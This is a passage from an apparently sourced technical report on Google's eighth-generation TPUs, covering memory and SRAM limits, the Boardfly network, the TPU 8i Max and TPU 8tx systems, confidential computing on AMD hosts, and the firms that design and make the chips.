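Vahdat's claim is easier to defend if the "active working set" means the data for the current layer. With 100 users on 64 chips, one layer's weights and cache come to about 130 MB per chip. TPU 8i could hold all of this while loading the next layer's data, whereas Ironwood's 128 MB would be too small for the current layer alone. With 10,000 users, the cache for a single layer is 2.6 GB per chip, so the chip has to process it in blocks. In both cases, almost all the data still have to come from HBM for every token.

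The extra SRAM may therefore be most valuable as working space. SemiAnalysis describes a case on Ironwood in which large blocks of cache filled the SRAM and left almost no room to load data in advance. Computing on smaller blocks increased decoding from 64,900 to 96,300 tokens a second. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters, so the gain may be different for large models, but the case shows how much speed a chip can lose when its SRAM is too small to keep the HBM busy.

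The results also depend on the model. Llama 3 405B needs about twice as much cache per token as the illustrative model, so one chip's SRAM would hold the cache for only about 1,600 tokens. Qwen3.5 needs less, because many of its layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

### How far Google followed its own researchers

Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. Earlier inference versions were generally scaled-down training systems. TPU 8i, announced three months later, is larger than its training counterpart and comes much closer to what they wanted, but it follows only one of their four main proposals, a lower-latency network. To reduce latency, they suggested placing computing circuits near the network connection, as the CAE does, and using a network layout with fewer hops, as Boardfly does.

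Their other three proposals concern memory. One is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory in the same way as HBM. A stack could hold 512 GB and read data as fast as the HBM4 stack they compare it with, which holds 48 GB. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it couldn't hold the KV cache, which changes with every token. But it could hold the weights, which don't change during inference, and the illustrative model's 400 GB of weights would fit in one stack. The other two proposals would put processors close to the memory or directly under or over it, which saves power and can increase bandwidth.

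TPU 8i has none of these, and Ma and Patterson consider the usual combination of high peak arithmetic and many HBM stacks a poor match for decoding. Google changed the network much more than the memory, which is understandable, since a chip takes two to three years to develop and high-bandwidth flash still poses unsolved software problems. But HBM speed is still the main limit on TPU 8i when it serves large numbers of users, as it is for Ironwood.

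### Why the chip suits reinforcement learning

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is decoding, and a few very long answers can delay each round. As the shorter answers finish, each read of the model's weights serves fewer answers. The chips can then refill the batch with new tasks, but if the next update needs every answer, it still has to wait for the longest one.

If the longest answer has 50,000 tokens, it takes 135 seconds at the 2.7 milliseconds per token in the example with 100 users, and 106 seconds with the CAE's hypothetical saving of almost 0.6 milliseconds per token. Low latency therefore shortens training even though no person is waiting for the answer. The software also usually generates several answers to the same task, and these can share the part of the cache that holds the prompt.

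TPU 8i can update the weights as well. At 14 bytes per parameter for BF16 training with Adam, the illustrative model needs 5.6 TB, not counting gradients and intermediate results. That would fill the HBM of 20 TPU 8i chips or 26 TPU 8t chips. The 64 chips in the example have 18.4 TB, so they could hold this data along with the weights and caches for generating answers. An operator could then alternate between training and generating answers on the same chips. Vahdat lists Tunix, Google's open-source software for reinforcement learning, among the tools for both new TPUs.

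Some agents also learn in simulated worlds. Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates them. An agent can't choose its next action until it has seen the result of the last one, so a slow simulator delays learning just as a slow decoder does.

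## Boardfly: how TPU 8i chips are connected

In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may have to go to any chip that holds experts, and its destination isn't known until the layer runs. The number of possible destinations is growing. *MoX* (Cohen, Amir and colleagues, 2026) lists 256 experts per layer for DeepSeek-V3, 512 for Qwen3.5 and 896 for Kimi K3, which sends each token to 16 of them. A torus is poorly suited to such traffic. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat as saying that Google's usual way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput".

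Gupta and Mugazambi give the example of 1,024 chips in a torus of 8 by 8 by 16. A message never has to go more than halfway around a ring:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

A hop is one link between two chips. The network's diameter, the number of hops between the two chips farthest apart, is 16. The average distance around a ring is a quarter of its length, so the average message takes 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 hops. TPU 8i's Boardfly network has a diameter of seven hops.

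### From board to pod

Boardfly has three levels:

1. A board holds four chips.
2. A group consists of eight boards, or 32 chips. Copper cables connect every board to every other. XPU.pub equates a group with a rack.
3. A pod consists of 36 groups, or 1,152 chips. Optical fibers connect every group to every other through optical circuit switches.

Each board has 16 external links, four per chip, and uses 11 of them within its group of eight boards. Seven links are enough to reach the other seven boards, so four of these connections can be double. The remaining five links on each board give the group 8 × 5 = 40 optical links. The group needs 35 of them to reach the other groups, which leaves five spare.

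SemiAnalysis' *Boardfly* describes the network as "a fabric of high-radix switches", meaning switches with many ports. That doesn't match Google's account, in which the TPUs link directly to each other and forward each other's messages.

### The longest route

Suppose a chip in group A has a message for a chip in group B, and neither is on a board with a fiber between the two groups. The message then takes up to seven hops:

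1. It crosses its own board to the chip with the right copper cable.
2. It travels over that cable to the board with the fiber to group B.
3. It crosses that board to the chip that holds the fiber.
4. It travels over the fiber to group B.
5. It crosses the board where it arrives.
6. It travels over a copper cable to the destination's board.
7. It crosses that board to the destination.

Krause (2026), in *Shiftfly*, modeled all 1,152 chips this way and measured a diameter of exactly seven.

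The count is based on a message crossing a board in one hop, but Google's descriptions of the board conflict. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the four chips form a ring, but describe them as "fully connected" in a caption. Opposite chips in a ring are two hops apart, so the route above could take 11 hops. Careful placement of the spare copper cables might shorten it, but full connection is the simpler explanation for Google's figure of seven. Vahdat and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also describe the chips as fully connected.

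The board is most likely fully connected, although one piece of evidence favors a ring. Cohen and colleagues put each link at 400 GB/s, and six such links add up to the 19.2 terabits a second that Google gives for each chip. A chip on a ring would have six links, two on the board and four outside, while a chip on a fully connected board would have seven. If the board is fully connected, the links are probably slightly slower than 400 GB/s or Google counts the total differently.

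The average route can be estimated from the same layout. If the cables are spread evenly over the chips, a chip is on average about 2.3 hops from the fiber that carries its message, so a message between groups takes about 2.3 + 1 + 2.3 = 5.6 hops. The average for the whole pod is about 5.5. Boardfly shortens the longest route by 56% but the average route by only about 30%. The spare cables would shorten the average route slightly more.

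Krause also calculated that, with seven links per chip, the smallest possible diameter for 1,152 chips is four. Boardfly does not reach that limit, but its regular structure has practical advantages because most of its links are short and made of copper. It has 40 optical links for 32 chips, or 1.25 per chip. A torus cube has 96 for 64 chips, according to Jouppi and colleagues, or 1.5 per chip.

### Why 1,152 chips but only 1,024 active

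Google says a pod has 1,152 chips, but Gupta and Mugazambi also write of "up to 1,024 active chips", which would fill 32 of the pod's 36 groups. Google doesn't explain the difference, but the other four groups are probably spares.

Jouppi and colleagues explain that Ironwood's pod is an unusual size because it includes spare cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each take up 128 of the pod's 144 cubes, and the other 16 can replace cubes that fail. Those 16 are one-ninth of the pod, the same share as four groups out of 36.

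Boardfly makes it easy to substitute a spare group for a failed one because, as Krause points out, any selection of groups from a fully connected set is itself fully connected. A job can therefore use any 32 working groups without moving a mirror. If each chip fails once in five years, as in the earlier example, a pod has a failure about every 38 hours. If each failure takes a whole group out of service, the four spares would last about six days without repairs.

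Google's totals for the pod include the spare chips. The launch slide that Bajarin describes lists 331.8 TB of HBM, which is 288 GB for each of 1,152 chips. A job on 1,024 chips has 295 TB and a peak speed of 10.3 EFLOPS, compared with 11.6 for the full pod.

### Fewer hops and lower latency

Google claims that Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for workloads that communicate a lot. That is a separate claim from the 56% reduction in diameter, because the number of hops is only one part of the time a message takes:

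time = fixed delay + hops × delay per hop + size ÷ bandwidth + waiting in queues

The fixed delay includes the time needed to prepare the message and to handle it on arrival. For a small message on an empty network, the last two terms are close to zero. If the fixed delay is as long as two hops, going from 16 hops to seven then cuts the total delay by 50%, from the equivalent of 18 hops to nine. If the fixed delay is as long as ten hops, the total falls by 35%, from 26 to 17.

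Measurements on GPUs suggest that fixed delays can be large. In *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) timed collectives on Nvidia H100 servers and found a fixed delay of 5.9 microseconds, plus 0.8 for every round of communication and 0.3 for every destination. They then modeled an all-to-all among 64 chips on two networks without switches, a torus and a "full mesh" in which each chip links directly to all the others in its row, in each of three directions. The full mesh needs three rounds instead of six. Excluding the time to send the data itself, their figures give about 17 microseconds for the full mesh and 22 for the torus, so halving the rounds saves only 24%. The delays on a TPU will be different, but those that don't depend on the number of rounds will also limit the benefit of a shorter route.

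Google has not said which workload or message size its 50% figure refers to, or what it compared Boardfly with. The figure might include the effect of links twice as fast as Ironwood's, or of the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which shortens delays on the chip. The reduction in diameter also depends on the baseline. Google compares diameters for 1,024 chips, but Ironwood's inference pods had only 256. If such a pod is a torus of 4 by 8 by 8, its diameter is ten. Boardfly's diameter would then be 30% smaller than that of the pods it replaces, while connecting 4.5 times as many chips.

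In a collective, the longest route matters more than the average one, because the chips have to wait for the last message. If each hop took 0.25 microseconds, nine fewer hops would save 2.25 microseconds per collective, or 0.4 milliseconds over the 180 collectives per token in the earlier example. That would be about 15% of the time per token with 100 users but only 2% with 10,000.

Boardfly also helps with large messages, because a message that crosses fewer links leaves more bandwidth for others. If each of 1,024 chips sends 1 GB in an all-to-all, spread evenly over all destinations, each group sends 1 GB to every other group. This takes 5 milliseconds over one fiber if the fiber carries 0.2 TB/s each way, like a link on TPU 8t. In the torus, the ring of 16 chips takes 10 milliseconds to carry its traffic.

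| | Torus, 8 by 8 by 16 | Boardfly, 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Longest route | 16 hops | 7 hops |
| Average route | 8 hops | about 5.5 hops |
| Optical links per chip | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| All-to-all with 1 GB per chip | 10 ms | about 5 ms |

### The Dragonfly network and its weakness

Boardfly is a variation on Dragonfly, a network design for supercomputers. *Technology-Driven, Highly-Scalable Dragonfly Topology* (Kim, Dally and colleagues, 2008) introduced Dragonfly to save on long cables, which dominate the cost of a large network. Linking every router directly to every other would take far too many ports, so the paper proposed treating a group of routers as one very large router that shares the long cables of all its members. Any message can then reach its destination over at most one long cable.

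Two of the world's fastest supercomputers use the design: Frontier, according to *Piper* (2026), and El Capitan, according to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026). In El Capitan, a message takes at most three hops between switches. Boardfly needs up to seven hops because the TPUs forward messages themselves and have far fewer links than a large switch.

A Dragonfly's weakness is that two groups may have only one cable between them. Kim and colleagues simulated a network of about 1,000 nodes in which every node sent its messages to the next group. With shortest-path routing, the 32 nodes in each group shared one cable, and throughput fell to 1/32 of capacity, or about 3%. On TPU 8i, 32 chips sharing a 200 GB/s fiber would get about 6 GB/s each, though each chip can send 1,200 GB/s over all its links. This could happen if a program put some of a model's layers on one group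 and the next layers on another, or copied many KV caches between two groups.

One remedy is to send each message to a randomly chosen third group first. This spreads the load over all the long cables, and in the simulation it raised throughput to just under 50%. But each message then crosses two long cables instead of one, so traffic that was already evenly spread gets only about half the capacity. On Boardfly, the longest route would grow to 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 = 11 hops.

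Adaptive routing takes the detour only when the direct route is busy. For each message, the router multiplies each route's queue length by its number of hops and chooses the route with the lower product. If 10 messages are waiting on a direct route of 3 hops and 4 on a detour of 5, the products are 30 and 20, so the router chooses the detour. But the router making the choice usually isn't the one attached to the long cable, so it detects congestion there only after the queues in between have filled up. Kim and colleagues had routers near the congestion delay reporting free space, so that routers farther away detected it sooner. With large buffers, this cut latency under moderate load more than twentyfold.

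Mixture-of-experts traffic is far more even than this worst case, but it can still overload some links. Cohen and colleagues, at the Technion and Nvidia, modeled a Boardfly network of 1,024 TPUs, using recorded DeepSeek-V3 traffic scaled up to a hypothetical model with about 4,000 experts. The busiest link carried up to 1.35 times the average load, and the bottleneck was always a cable between groups. One reason is that shortest-path routing can leave the extra capacity of doubled links unused.

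A token usually goes to several experts. If three of them are in the same distant group, simple routing sends three copies over the same fiber. Their method sends one copy, and the first chip to receive it passes it on to the other two. Weights computed in advance spread the remaining traffic over the available links. Together, these measures reduced the load on the busiest cable by up to 47% with training batches and 42% with inference batches. The team calculated these link loads but did not simulate the timing of the whole network.

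Google has not said how TPU 8i routes its messages. The optical switches could add capacity where traffic is heaviest. A job on 32 groups needs only 31 of each group's 40 optical links, so the switches could assign the other nine to the busiest pairs of groups. The switches' mirrors move too slowly to do this for individual tokens, so it would work only for traffic patterns that last.

### What a torus still does better

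A torus can grow much larger with only six links per chip, whereas each Boardfly group needs a link to every other group. Each group has 40 optical links, which limits Boardfly to 41 groups, or 1,312 chips. Connecting the 9,600 chips of a TPU 8t superpod this way would take 300 groups with 299 optical links each.

Operators could link several Boardfly pods instead. Krause estimates that four pods would have a diameter of 15, less than the 24 of a TPU v4 torus with 4,096 chips. But the 32 chips in each group would have to share five spare fibers for all their traffic to the other pods. Krause proposes a different arrangement of the fibers between groups, which would have a diameter of 11 with either one pod or four. It would be slower than Boardfly within one pod but faster across four.

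The torus also spreads traffic more evenly. Every chip has the same position in the network, so no cable is a natural bottleneck. Diameter hardly matters when chips add up gradients around rings, so the torus remains a good choice for TPU 8t.

Google's training pods are also simpler to program, according to Jouppi and colleagues, because their network has a single tier and programmers don't have to deal with a different bandwidth and latency at each level. Boardfly has three levels. Gupta and Mugazambi say the compiler handles them automatically, but it still has to assign experts to groups. According to ServeTheHome, TPU 8i also supports other topologies, which could suit some jobs better.

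### Compared with a switched rack

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through switches, so no GPU uses its own bandwidth to forward other GPUs' messages. On Boardfly, the average message occupies more than five links. If each chip could send 1.2 TB/s into an ideal switched network, the all-to-all in the example above would take 0.8 milliseconds instead of 5.

A Boardfly pod has 16 times as many chips as an NVL72 rack. A model spread over several NVL72 racks has to send some of its traffic over a slower network, while Google can keep up to 1,024 active chips on direct links. Choi and colleagues found that extending a switched network from 64 to 256 chips required a second layer of switches, which sharply raised the cost.

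They also compared the networks' throughput for the same cost by modeling DeepSeek-V3 on H100-class chips. The switched network had the highest throughput per chip in every case, but the networks without switches delivered 21% to 56% more throughput for the same cost, and the full mesh did best. The chips can compute on half of a large batch while exchanging data for the other half, so a slower network adds little delay. These results rest on retail prices and GPU measurements, and the team didn't model Boardfly. The full mesh is the most similar network in the comparison, since both use additional direct links to avoid long routes.

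The switched network's lead in raw throughput was largest for short conversations with a limit of 15 milliseconds per token. At that limit, batches are too small for computation to hide the communication time. Google designed TPU 8i for such fast responses, so a switched rack would compete with it most strongly there.

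## TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx: the two systems added in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, Google added two systems to the eighth generation, both built from chips it had already announced. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, for agents that work with very long contexts. TPU 8tx combines TPU 8t silicon with AMD host processors, for confidential inference and small-scale training. A new chip takes two to three years to develop, but Tom's Hardware quotes Google as saying that this modular approach delivers specialized systems "in a matter of months rather than years". *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that both will launch in 2027.

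Google has published few specifications for either system. Most figures in the table are derived from those of TPU 8i and TPU 8t.

| | TPU 8i Max | TPU 8tx |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Two TPU 8i chips in one package | Same as TPU 8t |
| Host processor | Not published | 5th Gen AMD EPYC |
| Network | Not published | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | Not published | Not published |
| Peak arithmetic, FP4 | about 20.2 PFLOPS (derived) | 12.6 PFLOPS |
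| SRAM | 768 MB (derived) | 128 MB (derived) |
| HBM capacity | 576 GB (derived) | 216 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | about 17.2 TB/s (derived) | about 6.5 TB/s (derived) |

The 576 GB is the least certain figure for TPU 8i Max, because Google promises double the HBM bandwidth but doesn't mention capacity. It is based on the assumption that each of the two chips keeps its eight stacks. There are no outside measurements of either system. The inference results SemiAnalysis published in September, the first from a third party for Ironwood, don't cover the eighth generation.

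### What TPU 8i Max changes for long contexts

A context window is the amount of material a model can consider at once. For Google's Gemini models, it is a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, according to *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026). The illustrative model used earlier for TPU 8i needs 123 KB of cache per token, so a million tokens need 123 GB. One TPU 8i takes 14.3 milliseconds to read that cache for each new token, and one TPU 8i Max takes 7.1 milliseconds.

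The next table compares 64 packages of each kind serving 100 users, with the same 1.8 milliseconds of waiting for other chips as in the earlier example.

| Context per user | Time per token, 64 TPU 8i | Time per token, 64 TPU 8i Max | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.7 ms | 2.3 ms | 1.2 times |
| 1 million tokens | 24.9 ms | 13.3 ms | 1.9 times |

With short contexts, waiting takes up most of the time, and faster memory barely reduces it. Doubling the bandwidth nearly doubles the speed at a million tokens per user, because almost all the time then goes into reading the caches.

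However, 64 packages of TPU 8i Max contain 128 chips, and 128 separate TPU 8i chips would read the same data just as fast. Google has doubled everything "in lockstep", as Google Cloud puts it, so TPU 8i Max still needs about 1,170 operations per byte of HBM traffic to keep its multipliers busy and still has 38 MB of SRAM per PFLOPS. A token therefore costs as much as before, unless Google charges less for a package than for two chips or the package shortens the waiting.

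Tom's Hardware suggests that doubling the memory bandwidth this way may be an alternative to moving to HBM4. If so, it uses a lot of silicon, since a single TPU 8i with HBM4 would have almost as much bandwidth without a second set of mostly idle multipliers.

The extra arithmetic is more useful in prefill. In standard attention, the model compares each token of the prompt with all the tokens before it. An 8,000-token prompt requires about 32 million comparisons and a million-token prompt requires about 500 billion, so 125 times as much text requires over 15,000 times as many comparisons. An agent that reads a large body of code and then writes a short answer may spend most of its time on prefill.

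The additional SRAM matters less for long contexts than the launch coverage implies. Dotson writes that more on-chip memory reduces the need to move data between processors, but 768 MB holds the illustrative model's cache for only about 6,250 tokens. That is less than 1% of a million-token context, and the rest still has to come from HBM.

### What the package does for communication

Two chips in one package can exchange data over a very short connection instead of through a board or cable. A job also needs half as many packages for the same amount of memory. If TPU 8i Max uses Boardfly with 32 packages in a group, a job that takes up two groups of TPU 8i chips would fit in one group. The longest route between packages would then fall from seven hops to three, and no message would cross an optical link.

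Google lists TPU 8i Max's compute, SRAM and HBM bandwidth as doubled, but not the bandwidth of its links to other packages. If the package has only the links of a single TPU 8i, its two chips have to share 19.2 terabits a second, which halves the network bandwidth per unit of compute. This would hurt the performance of mixture-of-experts models with large batches most. TPU 8i Max may also be harder to program, because it has four compute dies instead of TPU 8i's two, and programmers may have to divide a model among all of them.

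Google says the new system fits twice the silicon into the existing rack footprint, for more computing power per square foot and per watt. Doubling the silicon increases computing power per square foot, but not necessarily per watt, because two chips draw about twice as much power as one. Any gain per watt has to come from shorter connections or from parts that the two chips share, and Google has given no figure for it. The cooling system would also have to remove nearly twice as much heat from each rack. Density is most valuable to operators that have enough electricity but too little floor space. Google's largest sites seem to have more trouble getting electricity than space, but some customers who now install TPUs in their own buildings may be short of space.

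### TPU 8tx: a training chip sold for inference

The AMD processor sits in its own socket, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains, though Kitson describes it as integrated into the chip. Besides changing the host, Google replaced the torus network of TPU 8t with the Boardfly layout of TPU 8i.

According to TechRadar, Google claims that TPU 8tx has as little as half the latency of TPU 8t. In April it made nearly the same claim for the Boardfly network, a reduction of up to 50%, so the network probably accounts for most of the difference. Google has not said whether TPU 8tx has the Collectives Acceleration Engine. On TPU 8i the engine is on the I/O die, so TPU 8tx would have it only if Google combined TPU 8t's compute die with TPU 8i's I/O die.

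How much slower is it than TPU 8i at producing text? For the illustrative model on 64 chips, with 8,000 tokens per user and the same waiting time on both systems, the formulas give:

| Users at once | Time per token, TPU 8i | Time per token, TPU 8tx | Speed of TPU 8tx relative to TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 ms | 3.0 ms | 90% |
| 10,000 | 20.4 ms | 26.3 ms | 78% |

The loss comes from the lower memory bandwidth, and it would be larger if TPU 8tx lacks the acceleration engine and therefore waits longer. Still, a chip designed for training can serve models at a speed most customers would accept, so TPU 8t and TPU 8i differ in efficiency rather than ability. TPU 8tx isn't evidence that the loss is unimportant in general, because buyers who need confidentiality may be willing to pay more per token.

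Using the training chip makes sense for these buyers. TechRadar reports that Google wants them to be able to fine-tune models, distill them (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and train agents on private data without moving the data between clusters. This matters for data such as patient records or trading strategies, because every additional cluster that holds it must also be secured.

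Boardfly pods are much smaller than TPU 8t's superpods, which explains why Google recommends the system only for small-scale training. If TPU 8tx has pods like those of TPU 8i, a job on 1,024 chips would have a peak of about 12.9 EFLOPS, roughly a tenth of a superpod's. That is small only by the standards of frontier labs, since the job would have 221 TB of HBM, far more than the roughly 12.5 TB that a trillion-parameter model's training state takes up.

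### How confidential computing works

Companies routinely encrypt data that they store or send over a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on them. On an ordinary cloud server, the decrypted data then sit in memory, where they can be read by the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among several virtual machines. An administrator who controls the hypervisor, or an attacker who has broken into it, can also read them.

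Confidential computing uses the processor's hardware to prevent this. Google has offered it on ordinary servers since 2020, when it introduced Confidential VMs based on Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a feature of AMD's EPYC processors. TPU 8tx extends the protection to the accelerator. Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI lab's model on patient records, and the lab doesn't want anyone to copy its weights. In outline, the process works like this:

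1. The server starts a virtual machine. A security processor inside the EPYC chip generates an encryption key for that machine alone, as AIwire (2022) describes for an earlier generation.
2. The EPYC chip encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to host memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. The hypervisor doesn't have the key, so it sees only scrambled data.
3. The security processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with and signs it with a key tied to the chip. This is called attestation. The hospital and the lab check the signature against AMD's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprints differ.
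4. SEV checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it direct access to the protected memory.
5. Once these checks have succeeded, the lab releases its weights and the hospital its records, over encrypted connections that end inside the virtual machine.
6. The data travel to the TPU in encrypted form. The TPU has to decrypt them, because its multipliers can't work with encrypted numbers. While it computes, the hardware blocks access by other software.
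7. The answer returns to the hospital over an encrypted connection.

Encryption therefore protects the data in host memory and in transit, and isolation protects it inside the TPU. The lab sends its weights only after the attestation, because otherwise a dishonest operator could run altered software that copies them.

### Who is kept out

The system is supposed to keep out the hypervisor, the cloud company's administrators and other customers on the same server. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI and computing infrastructure, says customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

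Google also wants to protect data from people with physical access to the machine, which is harder. TechRadar reports that select customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centers, and that Lohmeyer sees less risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in third-party buildings. An attacker could try to tap the host's memory modules, but the data there are encrypted. HBM is harder to tap because it sits inside the TPU's package. The cables between TPUs are easier to reach, and they carry intermediate results from every layer. AMD says that such data stay encrypted in transit, but TechRadar notes that key security details remain unpublished. A buyer should ask whether the encryption covers the links between TPUs or only the path from the host.

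The customer still has to trust AMD, whose security processor holds the keys, and Google, which designs the TPU. Confidential computing also can't protect a company from its own software. An agent running inside the protected machine with all the necessary permissions can still send patient records to the wrong person. The operator can also switch off the server, even though it can't read the data.

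### The cost in speed

Google claims a near-zero performance penalty. No one outside the company has tested this, but it is plausible for ordinary inference, because little data passes between host and TPU once the model is running. TPU 8t connects to its host over 16 lanes of PCIe Gen5, which carry about 64 GB/s each way. If 64 chips share the illustrative model's 400 GB of weights, each receives 6.25 GB in about 0.1 seconds. After that, each chip reads the weights from its own HBM, and mostly tokens cross the link. Even if encryption halved the link's speed, loading would take 0.2 seconds and decoding would hardly slow down.

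The penalty could be larger for services that constantly move KV caches between HBM and host memory. It could also be larger if the TPUs have to encrypt all the data they send each other, because sending it already takes much of the time per token when there are few users.

### Why Google didn't use its own host processor

Google hasn't directly said why it chose AMD for TPU 8tx instead of its own Axion processor, but TechRadar found a strong hint in the company's documentation. Every supported configuration for Confidential VMs uses AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent, TDX, and none runs on Axion. Customers also can't currently attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, according to the documentation, so Google had to build that connection for TPU 8tx whichever processor it chose. Using Axion would have meant developing and qualifying the host's security as well.

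Google's experience with SEV probably mattered more than speed. The company has used SEV for six years, and its security experts have closely examined the firmware of AMD's security processor. Regulated companies want evidence that a system has withstood scrutiny, which a new design lacks. Gibson adds that the AMD host runs existing x86 software, so companies don't have to port their programs to Arm.

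Google chose AMD's Turin generation of EPYC processors over the newest one, Venice. TechRadar cites ServeTheHome's explanation that Turin matches the PCIe Gen5 connection of TPU 8t, which couldn't use the extra bandwidth of Venice's PCIe Gen6. Turin also suited Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027.

Another advantage of an outside supplier is that customers get evidence from a second company. Google runs the cloud and designed the accelerator, so if it also signed the attestation, customers would have only Google's word that it can't read their data. AMD's signature provides that evidence for the host, although customers still depend on Google for the TPU.

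## Who designs and makes the chips: Broadcom, MediaTek and the Marvell talks

Google designs the architecture of its TPUs but has no chip factories, and it relies on other firms to turn its designs into working chips. Broadcom, an American chip company, reportedly did this for TPU 8t, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese one, did it for TPU 8i. When Google announced the two chips in April 2026, it was in talks with a third designer, Marvell. Those talks led to a contract in July, but not for either of these chips.

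### From architecture to finished chip

A custom chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. The customer's architects decide what the chip contains, such as the size of the systolic array and the amount of SRAM. Engineers describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware.
2. In physical design, engineers place billions of transistors and route the wires between them. At 2 GHz, a signal has half a billionth of a second to reach its destination, so they rearrange the layout until every path is short enough.
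3. They add ready-made circuits that the design partner owns, above all those for high-speed links.
4. A contract manufacturer, in this case TSMC of Taiwan, prints the layout on silicon wafers. Correcting an error after this point can take months.
5. The packaging plant mounts the compute dies, the I/O die and the HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its method CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).
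6. After testing, other contractors build the packages into trays and racks.

The customer usually does the first step, and the design partner does most of the second and third and often manages the rest. The links between chips are a large part of what the customer pays for. Each eighth-generation TPU sends 9.6 terabits a second to its neighbors and receives as much. If one lane carries 200 gigabits a second, the chip needs 48 lanes in each direction. The circuits for these lanes must recover a signal that the cable has weakened and blurred, and only a few companies, including Broadcom and Marvell, are very good at designing them.

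### Who earns what

The design partner's income depends heavily on who buys the parts. Suppose a chip needs $3,000 of wafers and packaging and $3,000 of HBM. A partner that buys everything and keeps half the selling price as gross profit charges $12,000. If the customer buys the HBM itself and the partner earns the same margin on the rest, the customer pays $9,000 in total, a quarter less. These numbers are illustrative because Google's contracts are secret.

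Broadcom seems to work the first way, at least for packaging. In *谷歌牵手Marvell扩军TPU，北美AI芯片股权网愈织愈密*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 郑 (2026) quotes an analyst at the market researcher TrendForce, who says that Nvidia and Broadcom are the two largest buyers of CoWoS capacity and that Broadcom's share goes mainly into TPUs. MediaTek may have a narrower role. OODA Loop's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* describes MediaTek's work on Ironwood as design services. If that is right, Google would presumably buy more of the parts itself.

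Custom chips bring in a lot of revenue, but at lower margins than standard products. In August, Marvell forecast that its adjusted gross margin would fall from 58.9% to between 57.5% and 58.5% in the next quarter because of growing custom sales, according to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026) of its earnings call.

### What Broadcom and MediaTek have confirmed

Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a securities filing dated April 6. The first is a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" custom TPUs for future generations. The second is to supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied the 2031 date to both agreements, but in the filing the date follows only the second, and "up to" allows for an earlier end. Broadcom gave no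 prices or minimum volumes and didn't claim to be the only supplier. The filing also covers capacity that Anthropic will get through Broadcom from 2027.

None of this shows who worked on the eighth generation, because Broadcom signed for future TPUs and the design of TPU 8t must have been almost finished by then. heise online wrote that Google was said to have designed TPU 8t with Broadcom, as it did previous generations, and that MediaTek was reportedly taking the lead on TPU 8i. StorageReview gives the codenames Sunfish for TPU 8t and Zebrafish for TPU 8i. The reported division of work is plausible and fits Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B*, which places MediaTek on "cost-optimized TPUs". However, the evidence for it comes from press and analyst reports, not from a filing like Broadcom's.

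### 3 or 2 nanometers?

Reports disagree on which process TSMC uses to make the chips. According to heise online, at least the compute dies "apparently" come from TSMC's 2-nanometer process, while other reports name the older 3-nanometer process. Neither Google nor TSMC has said which is correct.

The 3-nanometer process seems somewhat more likely, because large dies suffer most from the defects of a new process. A common estimate is

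share of working dies = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, about 74% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimeter work, but only 9% of AI chips with an area of 8 square centimeters do. At 0.1 defects, the shares are 90% and 45%. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometers only in late 2025, and designers of very large chips usually wait until phone chips have been made on a new process. TPU 8i would lose a smaller share of its dies to defects than TPU 8t if its two compute dies are smaller, and spare circuits could keep some damaged dies usable in both chips. Google's efficiency figures don't help identify the process, since the switch from FP8 to FP4 could account for much of the gain.

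### How the Marvell talks became a contract

On April 19, three days before the launch, The Information's *Google in Talks With Marvell to Build New AI Chips for Inference* reported that the companies were discussing two chips, a new TPU for inference and a memory processing unit that would work alongside the TPU. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the talks. Christy (2026), in *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips*, relayed the story for Reuters, adding that the companies hoped to finalize the memory unit's design as soon as 2027 before handing it over for test production. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither Google nor Marvell immediately responded. Broadcom had announced its own agreements less than two weeks earlier.

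The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026) noted that no contract had been signed at that stage. According to The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips*, Google intended to produce almost two million of the memory units. In June, Saleem's *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (2026) reported that Marvell would also design a networking chip for a "TPUv8e", to be made by Intel on its 18A process. Neither the TPU nor the Intel order has been confirmed.

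A contract does exist now. In Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on August 19, the company disclosed that it and Google had signed a commercial agreement on July 29 for custom chips "that attach to the TPU ecosystem". Marvell named five types of chip, which partly match the earlier reports:

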